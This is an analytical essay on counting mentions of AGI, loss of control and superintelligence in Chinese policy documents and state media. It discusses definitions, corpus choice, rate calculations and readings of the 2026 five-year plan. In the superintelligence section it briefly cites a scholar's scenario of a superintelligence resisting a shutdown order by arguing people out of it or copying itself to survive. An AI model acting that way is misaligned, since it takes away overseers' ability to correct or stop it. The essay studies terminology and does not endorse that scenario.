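"Way to AGI" is a Chinese wiki for AI hobbyists that had attracted over two million visitors by 2025. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian found hundreds of documents on the wiki about topics such as choosing graphics processors, building simple chatbots and selling them. Only two articles dealt with AGI as a concept. The same person wrote both, mostly about business trends, and the first didn't explain what AGI is. The wiki recommends 129 foreign information sources, and Qian judged that three of them explicitly focus on AGI. It also ranks 26 AI leaders and quotes each of them, and two of the quotations discuss AGI.

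Neither side of the translation dispute explains this usage. On this wiki, "AGI" means little more than "AI", with some association with Silicon Valley and money, even if Hannas and Chang are right that the Chinese and English terms are interchangeable. "General-purpose AI" doesn't fit either, since nobody chose the name to describe a kind of software. A search that included the wiki would count every appearance of its name as a hit, and almost none of those hits would concern human-level AI.

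In an interview reproduced in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu said that most people at companies who talk about AGI have done no deep research on it and use the term to raise funds and attract attention. He pursues a rival approach, so he isn't a neutral judge. The same article says that companies often have no shared definition of AGI even internally. A rise in mentions during an investment boom may therefore reflect marketing more than expectations about AGI.

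### Loss of control without a settled definition

No single definition of 失控 ("loss of control") has become standard. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), says that Chinese literature has no established definition of the word as applied to AI. The Chinese text makes the stronger claim that no definition exists. Li Qiang, the military-law scholar who wrote it, doesn't describe a search of the literature, and the claim seems slightly too strong, since Li goes on to quote a white paper's description of "behavioural loss of control" in AI agents. But the entry is good evidence that a specialist looking for a standard definition couldn't find one.

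Li defines 失控 by starting from its general sense, the opposite of control. Under this definition, an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate in line with the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. A chatbot that invents a court case meets the first condition, and a drone with a broken radio link meets the second. Most analysts who count 失控 as a sign of worry about catastrophe have neither case in mind, so coders who followed Li's definition would accept many more hits as true mentions than coders looking for runaway machines.

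The examples broaden the word's meaning further. One, which Li takes from TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, is loss of control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The danger in this case is that terrorists obtain the knowledge and use it. English-speaking specialists would call this misuse, and usually treat it as a separate danger from AI that acts against its operators.

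Li also suggests borrowing two tests that courts use in international law to decide whether a state is responsible for an armed group's acts. Under "overall control", the state finances, trains or equips the group and helps organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires direct orders for the particular acts. A company that builds an AI agent and sets its tasks might well have overall control of it, but no effective control over a step that the agent chose for itself. The same incident could therefore count as a loss of control under the second test but not under the first.

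The English version of the entry in effect swaps two Chinese phrases. The Framework uses 脱离人类控制 ("break away from human control"), which becomes "loss of human control" in English. Li's introduction to that passage uses 失去人类控制 ("lose human control"), which becomes "slips beyond human control". Anyone counting "loss" in the translation would therefore count the passage where the Chinese has "break away" and miss the one where it has "lose".

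American and Chinese specialists have tried to make such differences visible. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that CISS and the Brookings Institution exchanged 20 terms for AI risks at an unofficial meeting in Munich in February 2025, and that each side then wrote its own definition of nine of them. Pairs of definitions like these would make good coding rules, because an analyst could sort the same Chinese passages under each definition and see how much the count changed.

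### Three concepts of risk from superintelligence

超级智能 ("superintelligence") seems to have a steadier core meaning, AI far beyond human ability, but scholars disagree about what kind of danger it poses. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, distinguishes the philosophers' "existential problem", the social scientists' "ontological risk" and the scientists' "catastrophic risk". Only "catastrophic risk" explicitly means very large harm. A paper on ontological risk might discuss how superintelligence changes people's understanding of themselves, but an analyst who searched for "superintelligence" near "risk" would count it alongside papers about human extinction.

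Yang is writing about catastrophe. He proposes that a superintelligence ordered to shut down should treat human beings as ends and obey, instead of talking people out of the order or copying itself to survive. Because his article on superintelligence includes this loss-of-control scenario, separate counts of the two topics can overlap. Alibaba's Eddie Wu also uses 超级人工智能 to mean AI beyond human ability, but he wants readers to draw a completely different conclusion, that it is the next stage after AGI and a goal for the industry.

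### What *anquan* appears next to

*Anquan* covers both safety and security, and translators have rendered it in different ways. Concordia AI pointed out in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the official English text of the Party's July 2024 resolution uses "safety" for AI, while translations of some earlier documents used "security". A reader of the official English text could easily mistake this switch for a change in Chinese policy. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* prints both words, separated by a slash.

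Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to infer what *anquan* means from the words around it. Their method, semantic network analysis, links words that occur close together more often than expected by chance. They collected official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025, including laws, executive orders and strategy documents. They split the Chinese texts into words using a standard program and a custom list of more than 200 policy terms. They then moved a 15-word window through each text and recorded which words appeared in it together.

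They scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI). A score of 0 means that two words share a window as often as chance predicts, and 1 means that they never appear apart. P(x) is the share of windows containing word x, and P(x,y) the share containing both words:

PMI = log₂ [P(x,y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))]

NPMI = PMI ÷ [−log₂ P(x,y)]

For example, the word 链条 ("chain", as in supply chain) appears in 60 windows, 安全 (*anquan*) in 2,294, and both together in 57. Guo and Zhang don't print the total number of windows, but their scores imply about 6,197. Since 安全 is in 37% of all windows, it would be expected by chance in about 22 of the 60 windows that contain 链条. It is in 57, about 2.57 times as many, and the base-2 logarithm of 2.57 is 1.36. The two words appear together in 0.92% of all windows, which makes the divisor 6.76. Dividing 1.36 by 6.76 gives 0.201, the score Guo and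 Zhang print.

| Word | Windows with the word | Also containing 安全 | Share | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 稳定 (stability) | 135 | 128 | 95% | 0.242 |
| 测评 (evaluation/testing) | 105 | 99 | 94% | 0.226 |
| 权益 (rights/interests) | 75 | 75 | 100% | 0.225 |
| 释放 (release) | 45 | 45 | 100% | 0.202 |
| 链条 (chain) | 60 | 57 | 95% | 0.201 |
| 社会 (society) | 562 | 357 | 64% | 0.189 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that *anquan* in China is "operationally synonymous" with maintaining social order because 稳定 ("stability") ranks first. The scores are too weak to support this, since 稳定 scores only slightly higher than "evaluation/testing", which points to technical checks. The ranking also depends partly on how common the words are. 稳定 and 链条 share the same proportion of their windows with 安全, but 稳定 is more common and scores higher. 权益 always appears near 安全 but still ranks below 稳定.

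The counts behind the ranking are also very small. A window that moves one word at a time covers each use of a word 15 times, so 135 windows correspond to about nine uses of "stability", and 105 windows to about seven uses of "evaluation/testing". Two or three more sentences about testing could have reversed the order. The American result is even more fragile, because the top neighbour of "safety" is "robustness", which appears in 15 windows, or a single use. The European link between "safety" and "health" has much more evidence, with 715 shared windows.

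Even a strong link between two words wouldn't show that they are synonyms. Drafters often put words side by side because they mean different things, and stability doesn't have to be social. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to provide 安全、稳定、持续 ("safe, stable and continuous") services, which is about keeping a product running. If *anquan* meant social order, 社会 ("society") should be one of the words most closely linked to it, but more than a third of the windows containing 社会 don't contain 安全. Guo and Zhang do show that Chinese drafters write about *anquan* together with testing, risk grading and registration as well as stability. A reader could check in a few minutes whether the nine or so passages refer to the stability of society or of a server.

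## Choosing the texts and turning counts into rates

Even after careful sorting, a count of mentions is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose an analyst finds 30 mentions of AI escaping human control in this year's Chinese policy texts, up from 15 last year. Officials may be writing about the danger more often, or the analyst may have collected twice as many texts. Comparing the two years makes sense only if the analyst used the same rule to choose texts for both.

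### Existing collections

AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, has one of the clearest rules for choosing texts. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory launched it with Purdue University in 2024. It includes laws, standards and similar documents that deal with AI "directly and substantively" (Arnold, Schiff and colleagues, *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*). One screener decides, leaving out documents that mention AI only in passing. Screeners also split up long documents that are mostly about other things and enter the AI portions separately. China's five-year plan could therefore become several documents, which would change any rate calculated per document.

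AGORA's coverage of China is thin. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* describes the collection of documents from outside the United States as ad hoc and lists Chinese central government documents among the next priorities. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which uses a language model to classify AGORA's documents, comes with a warning not to treat them as representative of the world. The archive also keeps growing, and Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026) had reached version 1.30.0 by June, so researchers need to state which version they counted.

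Language is also an obstacle because AGORA holds TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) as an unofficial English copy, which can't be used to count 失控. The copy's chapter on risk classification uses "loss of control" once, in a sentence about systems that fail because of improper use or outside attacks. The passage about AI trying to seize control from humans uses "uncontrollable" instead.

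A much smaller list on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, covers only China. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy* contains 40 documents and doesn't state how they were chosen. Sixteen date from 2024 and eight from 2025, but the difference may reflect how thoroughly the compilers searched more than how active Beijing was. The list has versions 1.0 and 3.0 of TC260's framework but not 2.0, and it lacks the 2026 five-year plan. The compilers call it an index of official documents, but it includes two scholars' drafts of an AI law.

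DigiChina and CSET seem to translate documents that they expect to interest readers, so a text that mentions AGI is more likely to be chosen. A growing share of AGI texts among the translations could mean that Chinese officials are writing about AGI more, or that American readers are asking about it more. CSET's Scout, a collection of summaries of Chinese articles on technology, can't show which explanation is right, because the Emerging Technology Observatory doesn't claim that the collection is comprehensive.

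Analysts often search for research papers in CNKI, a database of Chinese journals, theses and conference papers. *Rapid Developments in AI Research*, a brochure from East View, which sells access to CNKI abroad, puts CNKI's holdings in 2021 at nearly 167,000 journal articles on AI. The brochure also lists about 52,000 AI articles up to 2016 and 159,000 after that, a total of 211,000, so it isn't clear what East View counted as an article. Foreign access is also unreliable. In April 2023 CNKI suspended many foreign subscribers' access to dissertations and conference papers. An analyst abroad who repeated an old search after that could have found fewer mentions even if Chinese researchers had written more.

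Government websites have the original texts. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) studied how much official prose AI now writes. They searched the central government's policy library for State Council documents containing 人工智能 or related terms, and collected 68 from 2021, 50 from 2024 and 48 from 2025. These sets appear complete, because each is below the researchers' limit of 100 documents a year from each source. If so, mentions of AI have not been spreading through every kind of official text. Pages also disappear from government sites. The science ministry's live site had work briefings only from late 2023 onward, so Atkinson and O'Bryan took the briefings from the Internet Archive. A 2025 announcement about ethics guidelines, along with both its attachments, had disappeared from the ministry's site by the time they checked their data.

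Academics have built the largest collections. *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) describes a published corpus of central documents and a much larger working corpus, in which only about 22% of the documents are central. For *Reading China*, Chan and Zhong (2018) collected almost every article in *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, missing only 41 dates before 1952.

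| Collection | Texts | Period | Who or what decides what goes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA | About 1,000 documents, mostly American | Mostly since 2020 | One screener per document |
| Hugging Face list | 40 documents | 2017–2026 | The compilers, with no stated rule |
| CNKI | 167,000 to 211,000 articles on AI | 1983–2021 | The database's subject labels or search |
| State Council documents on AI | 185 documents | 2021, and 2024 to April 2026 | A keyword search |
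| Central policy corpus | 337,038 documents | 1949–2023 | The issuing body |
| All-levels policy corpus | 4,997,123 documents | 1921–2026 | A commercial database and government websites |
| *People's Daily* | 1,910,989 articles | 1946 to March 2019 | The newspaper's editors |

### Three rates

With the corpus fixed, an analyst can turn a count into a rate in at least three ways:

- Mentions per 10,000 characters: mentions divided by the number of characters in the corpus, times 10,000. Counting characters avoids having to split Chinese text into words.
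- Share of documents: documents with at least one mention, divided by all documents.
- Share of AI documents: documents with at least one mention, divided by the documents that deal with AI.

The rates can move in opposite directions. In the invented data below, a government publishes 1,000 documents a year, and AI goes from a specialist subject to a routine one.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|
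| All documents | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI documents | 50 | 250 |
| Characters | 4.0 million | 7.5 million |
| Mentions of the AGI term | 20 | 30 |
| Documents with a mention | 10 | 25 |
| **Mentions per 10,000 characters** | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| **Share of all documents** | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| **Share of AI documents** | 20% | 10% |

The number of mentions rises by half, and the share of all documents with a mention rises two and a half times. But the share of AI documents with a mention halves, because the agriculture and health ministries now write AI plans too and have little reason to mention AGI. The rate per 10,000 characters falls by a fifth because the new plans are long.

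All three results are correct. The share of all documents is the best guide to how often officials in general come across AGI, while the share of AI documents is better for judging what people who write about AI choose to emphasise. The rate per character allows for differences in length, but a single long report that repeats the term 50 times can dominate it. An analyst who publishes only one rate can get almost any headline from these data, so analysts should also publish the counts behind the rates.

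AI documents have multiplied in some places. MacroPolo's *AI Reigns and Blockchain Rises in Chinese State Media*, by Matt Sheehan, counts 11 references to AI in *People's Daily* in 2011 and 1,302 in 2020. These figures seem to count articles rather than individual mentions. A phrase that appeared in a constant 1% of those articles would have gone from about one article every nine years to 13 a year, without becoming more prominent in the newspaper's AI coverage.

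The third rate also depends on what counts as an AI document. A keyword rule would include any text containing 人工智能, even a plan for rural clinics that uses the term once. AGORA's screeners would probably exclude that plan, so their denominator would be smaller and the rate higher.

### Small numbers

Many counts of these terms are tiny. Statisticians often model rare events as a Poisson process, in which events occur independently and at a constant average rate. For a count of one, the usual 95% interval for the average runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. At the low end, the chance of seeing at least one event is about 2.5%, and at the high end, the chance of seeing no more than one is also about 2.5%. For a count of zero, the interval runs from 0 to about 3.7, which overlaps heavily with the interval for one. So if a newspaper mentions superintelligence once this year and didn't mention it last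 year, that is no evidence of a trend.

Larger counts can also mislead. If the underlying rate stayed the same, 30 mentions would still split between two years at least as unevenly as 10 and 20 about one time in ten. For 60 mentions, the chance of a split at least as uneven as 20 and 40 is about one in 75.

This arithmetic may not apply to the five-year plan, which has a single sentence on AGI. An analyst who reads the whole plan knows the exact count and has no sampling error to estimate. The sentence is also not there by chance, since officials go through such a document word by word, and somebody proposed it or let it stand. A term's first appearance in a plan can therefore reflect a real decision, even though the same change in a newspaper would mean very little. The Poisson interval would help estimate how often the term would appear if the same officials drafted many plans in the same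 circumstances, but only if mentions were independent.

For newspapers, the Poisson interval is usually too narrow. One speech by Xi Jinping can lead to dozens of articles in a week, all with the same phrase, so the yearly totals vary more than counts of independent events would.

### Copies

When local governments copy a fixed formula from Beijing, many mentions come from one decision. Atkinson and O'Bryan skipped a section of the internet regulator's website because it was mostly Xi's speeches, which every ministry's site repeats verbatim. Local officials also copy from each other. Sixth Tone (2025) reported that several provinces had begun campaigns against copy-pasting in local government. In one Shanxi county, a report on a flood-control inspection shared 320 of its 390 characters with a report from four days earlier about another official's visit to a scenic area.

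Luo, Wang and Yang's *Laboratories of Autocracy* traces 3.7 million policy documents and government work reports from the past two decades to 115,679 distinct policies, or about one policy for every 32 documents. At that ratio, 100 documents that mention AGI would trace to about three policies.

Chang and colleagues studied copying in AI policy more directly by training a language model to judge whether a later directive continued an earlier one's policy, changed it or dealt with something else. The model agrees with experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, though that agreement is only moderate (a kappa of 0.52). Among pairs of AI directives on the same policy, the later one changed something in about half the central cases but only a quarter of the provincial ones. Provincial documents made up 94% of all the pairs, so a simple count over such a corpus would mostly measure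 provincial governments, where new decisions are rarer.

Local mentions aren't always copied from central documents. The Jamestown Foundation dates the first local AGI initiatives to 2020, and Luo and colleagues found that local officials used to create many policies themselves, but that policymaking has become much more centralised since 2013. Counts could therefore rise without more decisions being made, because more local documents now follow a central one.

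A program can remove much of the duplication. It cuts each document into clauses, measures how much text each pair of clauses shares, and groups the pairs that share more than a set threshold. The analyst counts each group once, under the date of its oldest clause, and reports the number of copies separately as a measure of how far the wording spread. The result depends on the threshold. At 90%, the program would treat the two Shanxi reports as independent, because they share only 82% of their characters.

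It is better to report central, provincial and local counts separately than to give copies less weight, for example by counting a central document as 1 and a provincial one as 0.1. The data don't justify any particular weights, and different weights can produce a different trend. Altered copies should also be counted separately, because a province that adds a deadline to Beijing's language about exploring AGI has made a decision of its own.

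### Counting Party phrases in *People's Daily*

*People's Daily* has been the favourite corpus for this kind of work because the Party controls it closely and its archive is long. Qian Gang, a veteran Chinese journalist, developed phrase counting at the China Media Project, a research group that began at the University of Hong Kong. He tracked how often the newspaper used the Party's fixed formulas and treated a formula's rise or disappearance as a sign of its political standing.

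The project still counts names and phrases. *Xi Jinping*, published on the project's Lingua Sinica website, defends the choice of *People's Daily* by saying that its page numbers and density of text have been very consistent and its language is formal and repetitive. Chan and Zhong's data support only part of this. The number of articles grew from thousands to tens of thousands a year, and the share on the front page fell from 52% in one quarter of 1946 to 5.8% in one quarter of 2010. A long series from *People's Daily* therefore needs a denominator too.

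Counts can show that mentions fell without showing why, as a dispute in 2025 illustrates. Some observers thought Xi was losing power because state media seemed to mention him less. In July, Lingua Sinica reported 157 headlines with Xi's name in the second quarter, compared with 177 a year earlier, and attributed the drop mostly to incomplete data for June. Over the full year, however, the number did fall, by 21%. Lingua Sinica still didn't interpret this as a loss of power, since Xi appeared in nearly 600 headlines, more than three times as many as the premier. Xi had also travelled less, and the newspaper prints a separate front-page article for each foreign leader he meets at a summit. AGI mentions could similarly depend on the calendar, rising around each big AI conference.

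A term can become rarer as its subject becomes more important. References to semiconductors in *People's Daily* dipped in 2020, when American restrictions were threatening China's supply of advanced chips. Sheehan suspected that the Party was avoiding foreign attention. Zhong (2024) gives another example in *How the Policy Change Index Can Help Us Understand China's Next Moves*: the newspaper used the word "US" less after Xi came to power, apparently because it had little good to print about the country.

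Chan and Zhong's Policy Change Index tracks changes in what editors put on the front page instead of counting phrases. They trained a program on five years of articles at a time to predict from the text which ones had run on the front page, then tested it on newer articles. The index rose when the program's accuracy changed sharply, because this meant the editors' priorities had probably changed. Its rises matched the start of the Great Leap Forward in 1958, the Cultural Revolution in 1966 and the economic reforms of 1978, as well as a faster phase of reform in 1993 and a slowdown in 2005, often months ahead. But Chan and Zhong built the index in 2018, after all these events, so none of the matches was a real forecast.

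Zhong reports one later success. The index gave no sign that China would make major concessions in trade talks with the United States, and the talks collapsed two weeks later. A forecast that nothing will change is fairly easy to get right. *Predicting Authoritarian Crackdowns* (Chan and Zhong, 2021) adapted the method to predict whether and when Beijing would crack down on the Hong Kong protests. Beijing imposed a national security law in June 2020 but didn't send in the army, so whether such a forecast succeeded depends on what counts as a crackdown.

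Chan and Zhong acknowledge that the index can miss changes the government doesn't want to announce and can react to changes unrelated to policy. Counting phrases has a similar weakness. When China ended its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, officials justified the decision by citing economic growth and social stability, according to Chang and colleagues. Counting only epidemic-control terms would have missed that justification. The index also seems too coarse for tracking AGI, since a few more articles about AGI would hardly affect how well a program predicts the whole front page.

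### The missing series

No one appears to have published a time series of AGI or loss-of-control terms over a fixed Chinese corpus. Claims that such language is becoming more common in China therefore rest mainly on comparisons between selected documents. MacroPolo's series comes closest, but Sheehan searched only for 人工智能 and 机器学习 ("machine learning"), and the data end two years before ChatGPT came out. Atkinson and O'Bryan included 通用人工智能 (AGI) in their search of government documents, but it added no documents because they also searched for 人工智能, which is part of the longer term. They don't report how many documents contained the AGI term.

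*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) provides an English-language model, based on about 30 years of the *New York Times*. The researchers tagged paragraphs that expressed particular hopes and fears about AI, grouped them by article, and calculated the share of each year's AI articles that contained each hope or fear. By this measure, fear of losing control had more than tripled since the 1980s.

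A modest Chinese version wouldn't take long. Atkinson and O'Bryan's 185 State Council documents cover 2021 to early 2026, except for 2022 and 2023. Adding those two years would probably bring the total to about 300. Analysts could search all of them for AGI and loss-of-control terms, check the hits by hand and publish the counts by year. The results wouldn't cover ministry documents, standards or newspapers, but the denominator for calculating rates would be known.

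## AGI and superintelligence in national plans

The AGI term occurs three times in the national texts on AI that analysts cite most. It appears once in the State Council's AI plan of July 2017, once in a Politburo text of April 2023, and once in the five-year plan of March 2026. Comparable texts from the same years don't contain it. The five-year plan has no term for superintelligence, and no analyst who searched the other texts for AGI reports finding one there.

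| Text | AGI term | Wording on AGI or the nearest thing to it |
|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, July 2017 | 1 | "General AI" models and theories, in a box of research topics |
| Politburo study session on AI, October 2018 | 0 | A call to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | 1 | "Importance should be attached" to developing general AI |
| Politburo study session on AI, April 2025 | 0 | AI as a "strategic technology" |
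| State Council "AI+" opinions, August 2025 | 0 | Targets for the spread of AI devices and agents |
| Government work report, March 2026 | 0 | AI agents and open-source models |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | 1 | "Explore" development paths for general AI |

The Jamestown Foundation concedes that Xi Jinping didn't use the term "AGI" in 2018. Chan found no mention of AGI in Xi's April 2025 remarks and no direct reference to it in the "AI+" opinions. Johanna Costigan found no mention of it in the work report (DigiChina *Forum*, 2026).

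### The wording

The meaning of the 2017 phrase is unclear, but Chan's description of it as a mention "in passing" seems right, because general AI isn't listed in the plan's goals for 2020 or 2030. According to DigiChina's full translation of the staged goals, the plan aims for important progress on swarm intelligence and four other kinds of AI by 2020, and for major breakthroughs in several fields, including swarm and brain-inspired intelligence, by 2030.

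The Politburo's sentence of April 2023 came from a meeting held on the 28th to review the economy. Heide's 2023 post for the research organisation GovAI, *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, calls it a meeting, but Concordia AI calls it a study session, and Chan uses both names. The Chinese sentence that Heide quotes opens with 会议指出, "the meeting pointed out". At a study session, members instead hear a lecture on one subject and Xi then comments on it.

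The difference matters because the Politburo makes policy at its meetings, so the sentence has more authority than a remark at a study session would. But it was one line in a summary about the whole economy, which suggests that the leaders gave AGI less attention than Concordia AI's label implies. Xi seems not to have used the term at the two study sessions that were about AI. In the 2023 sentence, the Politburo also asked officials to build an "innovation ecosystem" and guard against risks.

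Within weeks, Beijing's city government published two documents with the AGI term in their titles. City officials planned to pool computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and to borrow more from neighbouring Tianjin and Hebei. They also wanted to share training data through a partnership with nine initial members. Neither Heide nor the Jamestown Foundation counts the mentions in these documents. Including them would raise the total considerably, but they are municipal policies, not national ones. The two levels are easy to confuse because English-language writers also use "Beijing" to mean the national government.

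The "AI+" opinions of August 2025 are the hardest text to reconcile with a steady rise of AGI in national policy, because they set out the State Council's programme for spreading AI through the economy up to 2035. According to CSET's translation, *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the opening section aims for new smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. These are adoption targets, and the section sets none for AI capabilities. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the opinions made AGI a national goal, but it calls the capabilities "AGI-adjacent", and none of the Chinese phrases it quotes from the opinions contains the term for AGI.

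The five-year plan's mention of AGI is in Chapter 12, in a section on models and algorithms. The National People's Congress encourages work there on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, and the sentence ends with 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". Concordia AI and Trivium China both read "explore" as cautious, and the rest of the plan supports that reading. 探索 occurs more than 40 times, mostly for tentative measures such as spring and autumn school holidays, more years of compulsory schooling and changes to the taxation of capital gains. For chips, machine tools and basic software, the drafters call for "extraordinary measures" and "decisive breakthroughs". They also leave AGI off their list of future industries, which includes fusion power and brain-computer interfaces.

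The list of technologies in the first half of the sentence is better evidence that the drafters are open to several approaches than the plural in "paths" is. Costigan reads "pathways" as a sign of a longer-term goal, but 路径 has no plural form, so "explore a development path for general AI" would be an equally good translation.

An exact search misses the near-variant 类脑通用智能系统 ("brain-inspired general intelligence system"). The plan calls on researchers to 构建 ("build") such a system, not just explore a path towards it. An analyst who also counts this phrase would find two mentions in the plan, with the more strongly worded one in an entry on brain science, next to new treatments for brain diseases.

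Even the wording about exploring wasn't new. Beijing's city measures of May 2023 contain the phrase 探索通用人工智能新路径, "explore new paths to general AI". The national version has 发展 ("development") where the city's has 新 ("new"). The national drafters may have borrowed the phrase, but its parts are common enough that they could have written it independently. According to CSET's summary, the State Council's 2025 opinions had also advocated research on "various AI paths", and the five-year plan then specified general AI as the goal.

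### Which mention counts as the first

Trivium China describes the five-year plan's mention as "the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document". Concordia AI calls it the first in such a document since the Politburo's mention in 2023. In the thread *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant dismissed an earlier example from 2017 because that document was not a five-year plan. These claims can all be true because each covers a different set of documents.

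| Documents counted | The mention of March 2026 is |
|---|---|
| Five-year plans only | The first |
| All national plans, if the 2017 phrase doesn't mean AGI | The first |
| All national plans, if the 2017 phrase does mean AGI | The first since 2017 |
| National plans and Politburo summaries | The first since April 2023 |
| All official texts, including those of ministries and cities | One of many |

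Concordia AI's claim is the safest, apart from its name for the 2023 occasion. It covers only the past three years, so the meaning of the 2017 phrase doesn't affect it. The word "major" has to exclude only lesser texts, such as the industry ministry's funding round for general AI or the notice on AGI projects that Shanghai officials issued in April 2025. Trivium China's claim depends on a modest reading of the 2017 phrase and on not counting a Politburo summary as a policy document. Both judgements are defensible, but readers can't tell from the word "first" alone that Trivium China has made them.

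Claims about 2023 have the same problem. Heide wrote that a Politburo meeting's summary had promoted general AI for the first time, which anyone can check against earlier summaries. The Skeptic in ChinaTalk's staged debate claims more broadly that China's top leaders had never used the term before. That is true only if the 2017 phrase means something else or the State Council, which the premier heads, doesn't count as top leadership.

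Describing a mention of AGI as a "first" can also suggest a trend. In the table of national texts, the counts are 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 1, with the last two from the same fortnight. Numbers this small are compatible with rising, falling or constant interest in AGI.

### Why the same record supports opposite readings

The Jamestown Foundation concluded in October 2025 that AGI had been part of Beijing's strategy since 2017 and had become central to it. Four months later, Chan concluded that Chinese policymakers didn't seem focused on AGI. In 2023, Heide had seen interest growing from a low base. The three largely agree about where the term occurs and disagree mostly about what else counts as evidence.

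The Jamestown Foundation says that "frontier" has always included AGI in the Party's vocabulary. The 2017 plan lists general AI as a research topic. The foundation therefore infers that AGI was one of Xi's aims when he urged scientists in 2018 to venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontiers, and it reads his later remarks on basic research the same way.

This argument is too broad, because it works for every topic in the 2017 plan. It works better for swarm intelligence than for AGI, since the drafters included swarm intelligence in their goals for both 2020 and 2030, but nobody argues that swarms have been central to China's AI strategy. The five-year plan uses "frontier" even more broadly. Its box of frontier research projects has eight entries, including nuclear fusion, drug development and polar exploration, and the AI entry doesn't contain the AGI term.

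The word "general" can also be mistaken for a reference to AGI. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its officials to plan for "general large models and industry-specific large models" together. "General" is the opposite of "industry-specific" here, so the ministry almost certainly meant models that suit many industries. The Jamestown Foundation, however, took the instruction as a sign that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. The five-year plan uses the same pair of terms in the sentence after the one on AGI.

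The foundation describes the state, elite laboratories and companies as parts of one system that the Party directs. On that basis, it cites a speech in which Alibaba's Eddie Wu calls AGI a certainty as evidence of what the Party-state believes. But Chan quotes the same speech to argue that company leaders talk about AGI while officials mostly don't.

Which of them is right depends on how closely officials direct the companies. In DigiChina's forum, Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management argued that officials make the state's priorities the cheapest option, for example by proposing a 20% price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, rather than telling companies which models to build. Such incentives reward companies for using Chinese hardware, even if those companies don't care about AGI. If Sun is right, Wu's ambitions are weak evidence about Beijing's.

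Inferring companies' aims from government plans is just as risky. An article in The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, criticises analysts for taking Beijing's focus on economic uses of AI as a sign that China isn't interested in AGI. According to the article, this led people to underestimate Chinese laboratories, and the models Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 then surprised them. These releases show that the laboratories are working at the frontier, but the releases don't make AGI any more prominent in the plans.

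Chan gives actions more weight than words. If Beijing were racing to AGI, he would expect it to import as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, bring the country's computing power under central control and stop companies from giving away their best models. In February 2026 he saw Beijing doing none of these things.

The five-year plan, published a month later, doesn't change this much. It calls for officials to study the case for ultra-large computing clusters and to strengthen national monitoring and scheduling of computing power. But it also calls for market-based construction and operation of computing facilities, and more support for open source. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's forum, sees the planned national computing network as a way to make full use of the hardware China already has.

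Chan's tests seem well suited to detecting an all-out national race but are less useful for detecting a slower pursuit of AGI. A government that wanted to reach AGI eventually with Chinese chips might limit chip imports for that reason. It might also encourage open models so that Chinese laboratories could build on each other's work.

Much of ChinaTalk's early-2025 debate is about money. The Believer points out that the Bank of China has promised 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for AI over five years. The Skeptic replies that this is only $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year planned for Stargate, an American data-centre project. The Chinese money must also pay for work on robots, new materials and low-flying aircraft. ChinaTalk judges the Skeptic's case to be stronger.

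The comparison is fair as evidence about a race, but spending also depends on what a country can afford and which chips it can buy. ChinaTalk also counts people as believers in AGI only if they expect AI that surpasses humans in essentially all relevant areas, probably within years rather than decades. Officials who expected such AI in 30 years would count as sceptics, yet they might well write "explore development paths for general AI" into a plan.

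In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo argued that the plan's ambitions are more than rhetoric, citing some Chinese banks' aim to increase their loans to innovative companies by around 30%. This is evidence that the government is serious about technology, but such loans can pay for chips and robots as easily as for AGI research.

The Politburo mentioned general AI in April 2023, and Beijing's city government followed with detailed policies on large models. Heide inferred from this order that the city was putting national policy into practice, and saw a clear shift towards the approach of OpenAI and DeepMind. But the Jamestown Foundation dates the city's support for an institute for general AI to 2020. The city also published its measures on 23 May, only 25 days after the Politburo meeting, so officials had probably begun drafting them before it. Heide was right that policymakers were turning to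 large models, which feature in the 2025 work report and the five-year plan, but the term AGI didn't spread through national texts in the same way.

Costigan called the official signals on AGI "tellingly sparse", but also thought it telling that there were any. In her view, AGI was important enough for a five-year plan but not pressing enough for a work report, which sets priorities for only one year. Two other texts don't fit this explanation. The "AI+" opinions extend to 2035 but don't mention AGI, while the Politburo did mention it at a meeting about current economic policy.

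Some mentions of AGI may reflect fashion. The Politburo used the term a few months after ChatGPT came out, when AGI was a popular subject. Trivium China noted that AI agents also entered the five-year plan only months after becoming popular.

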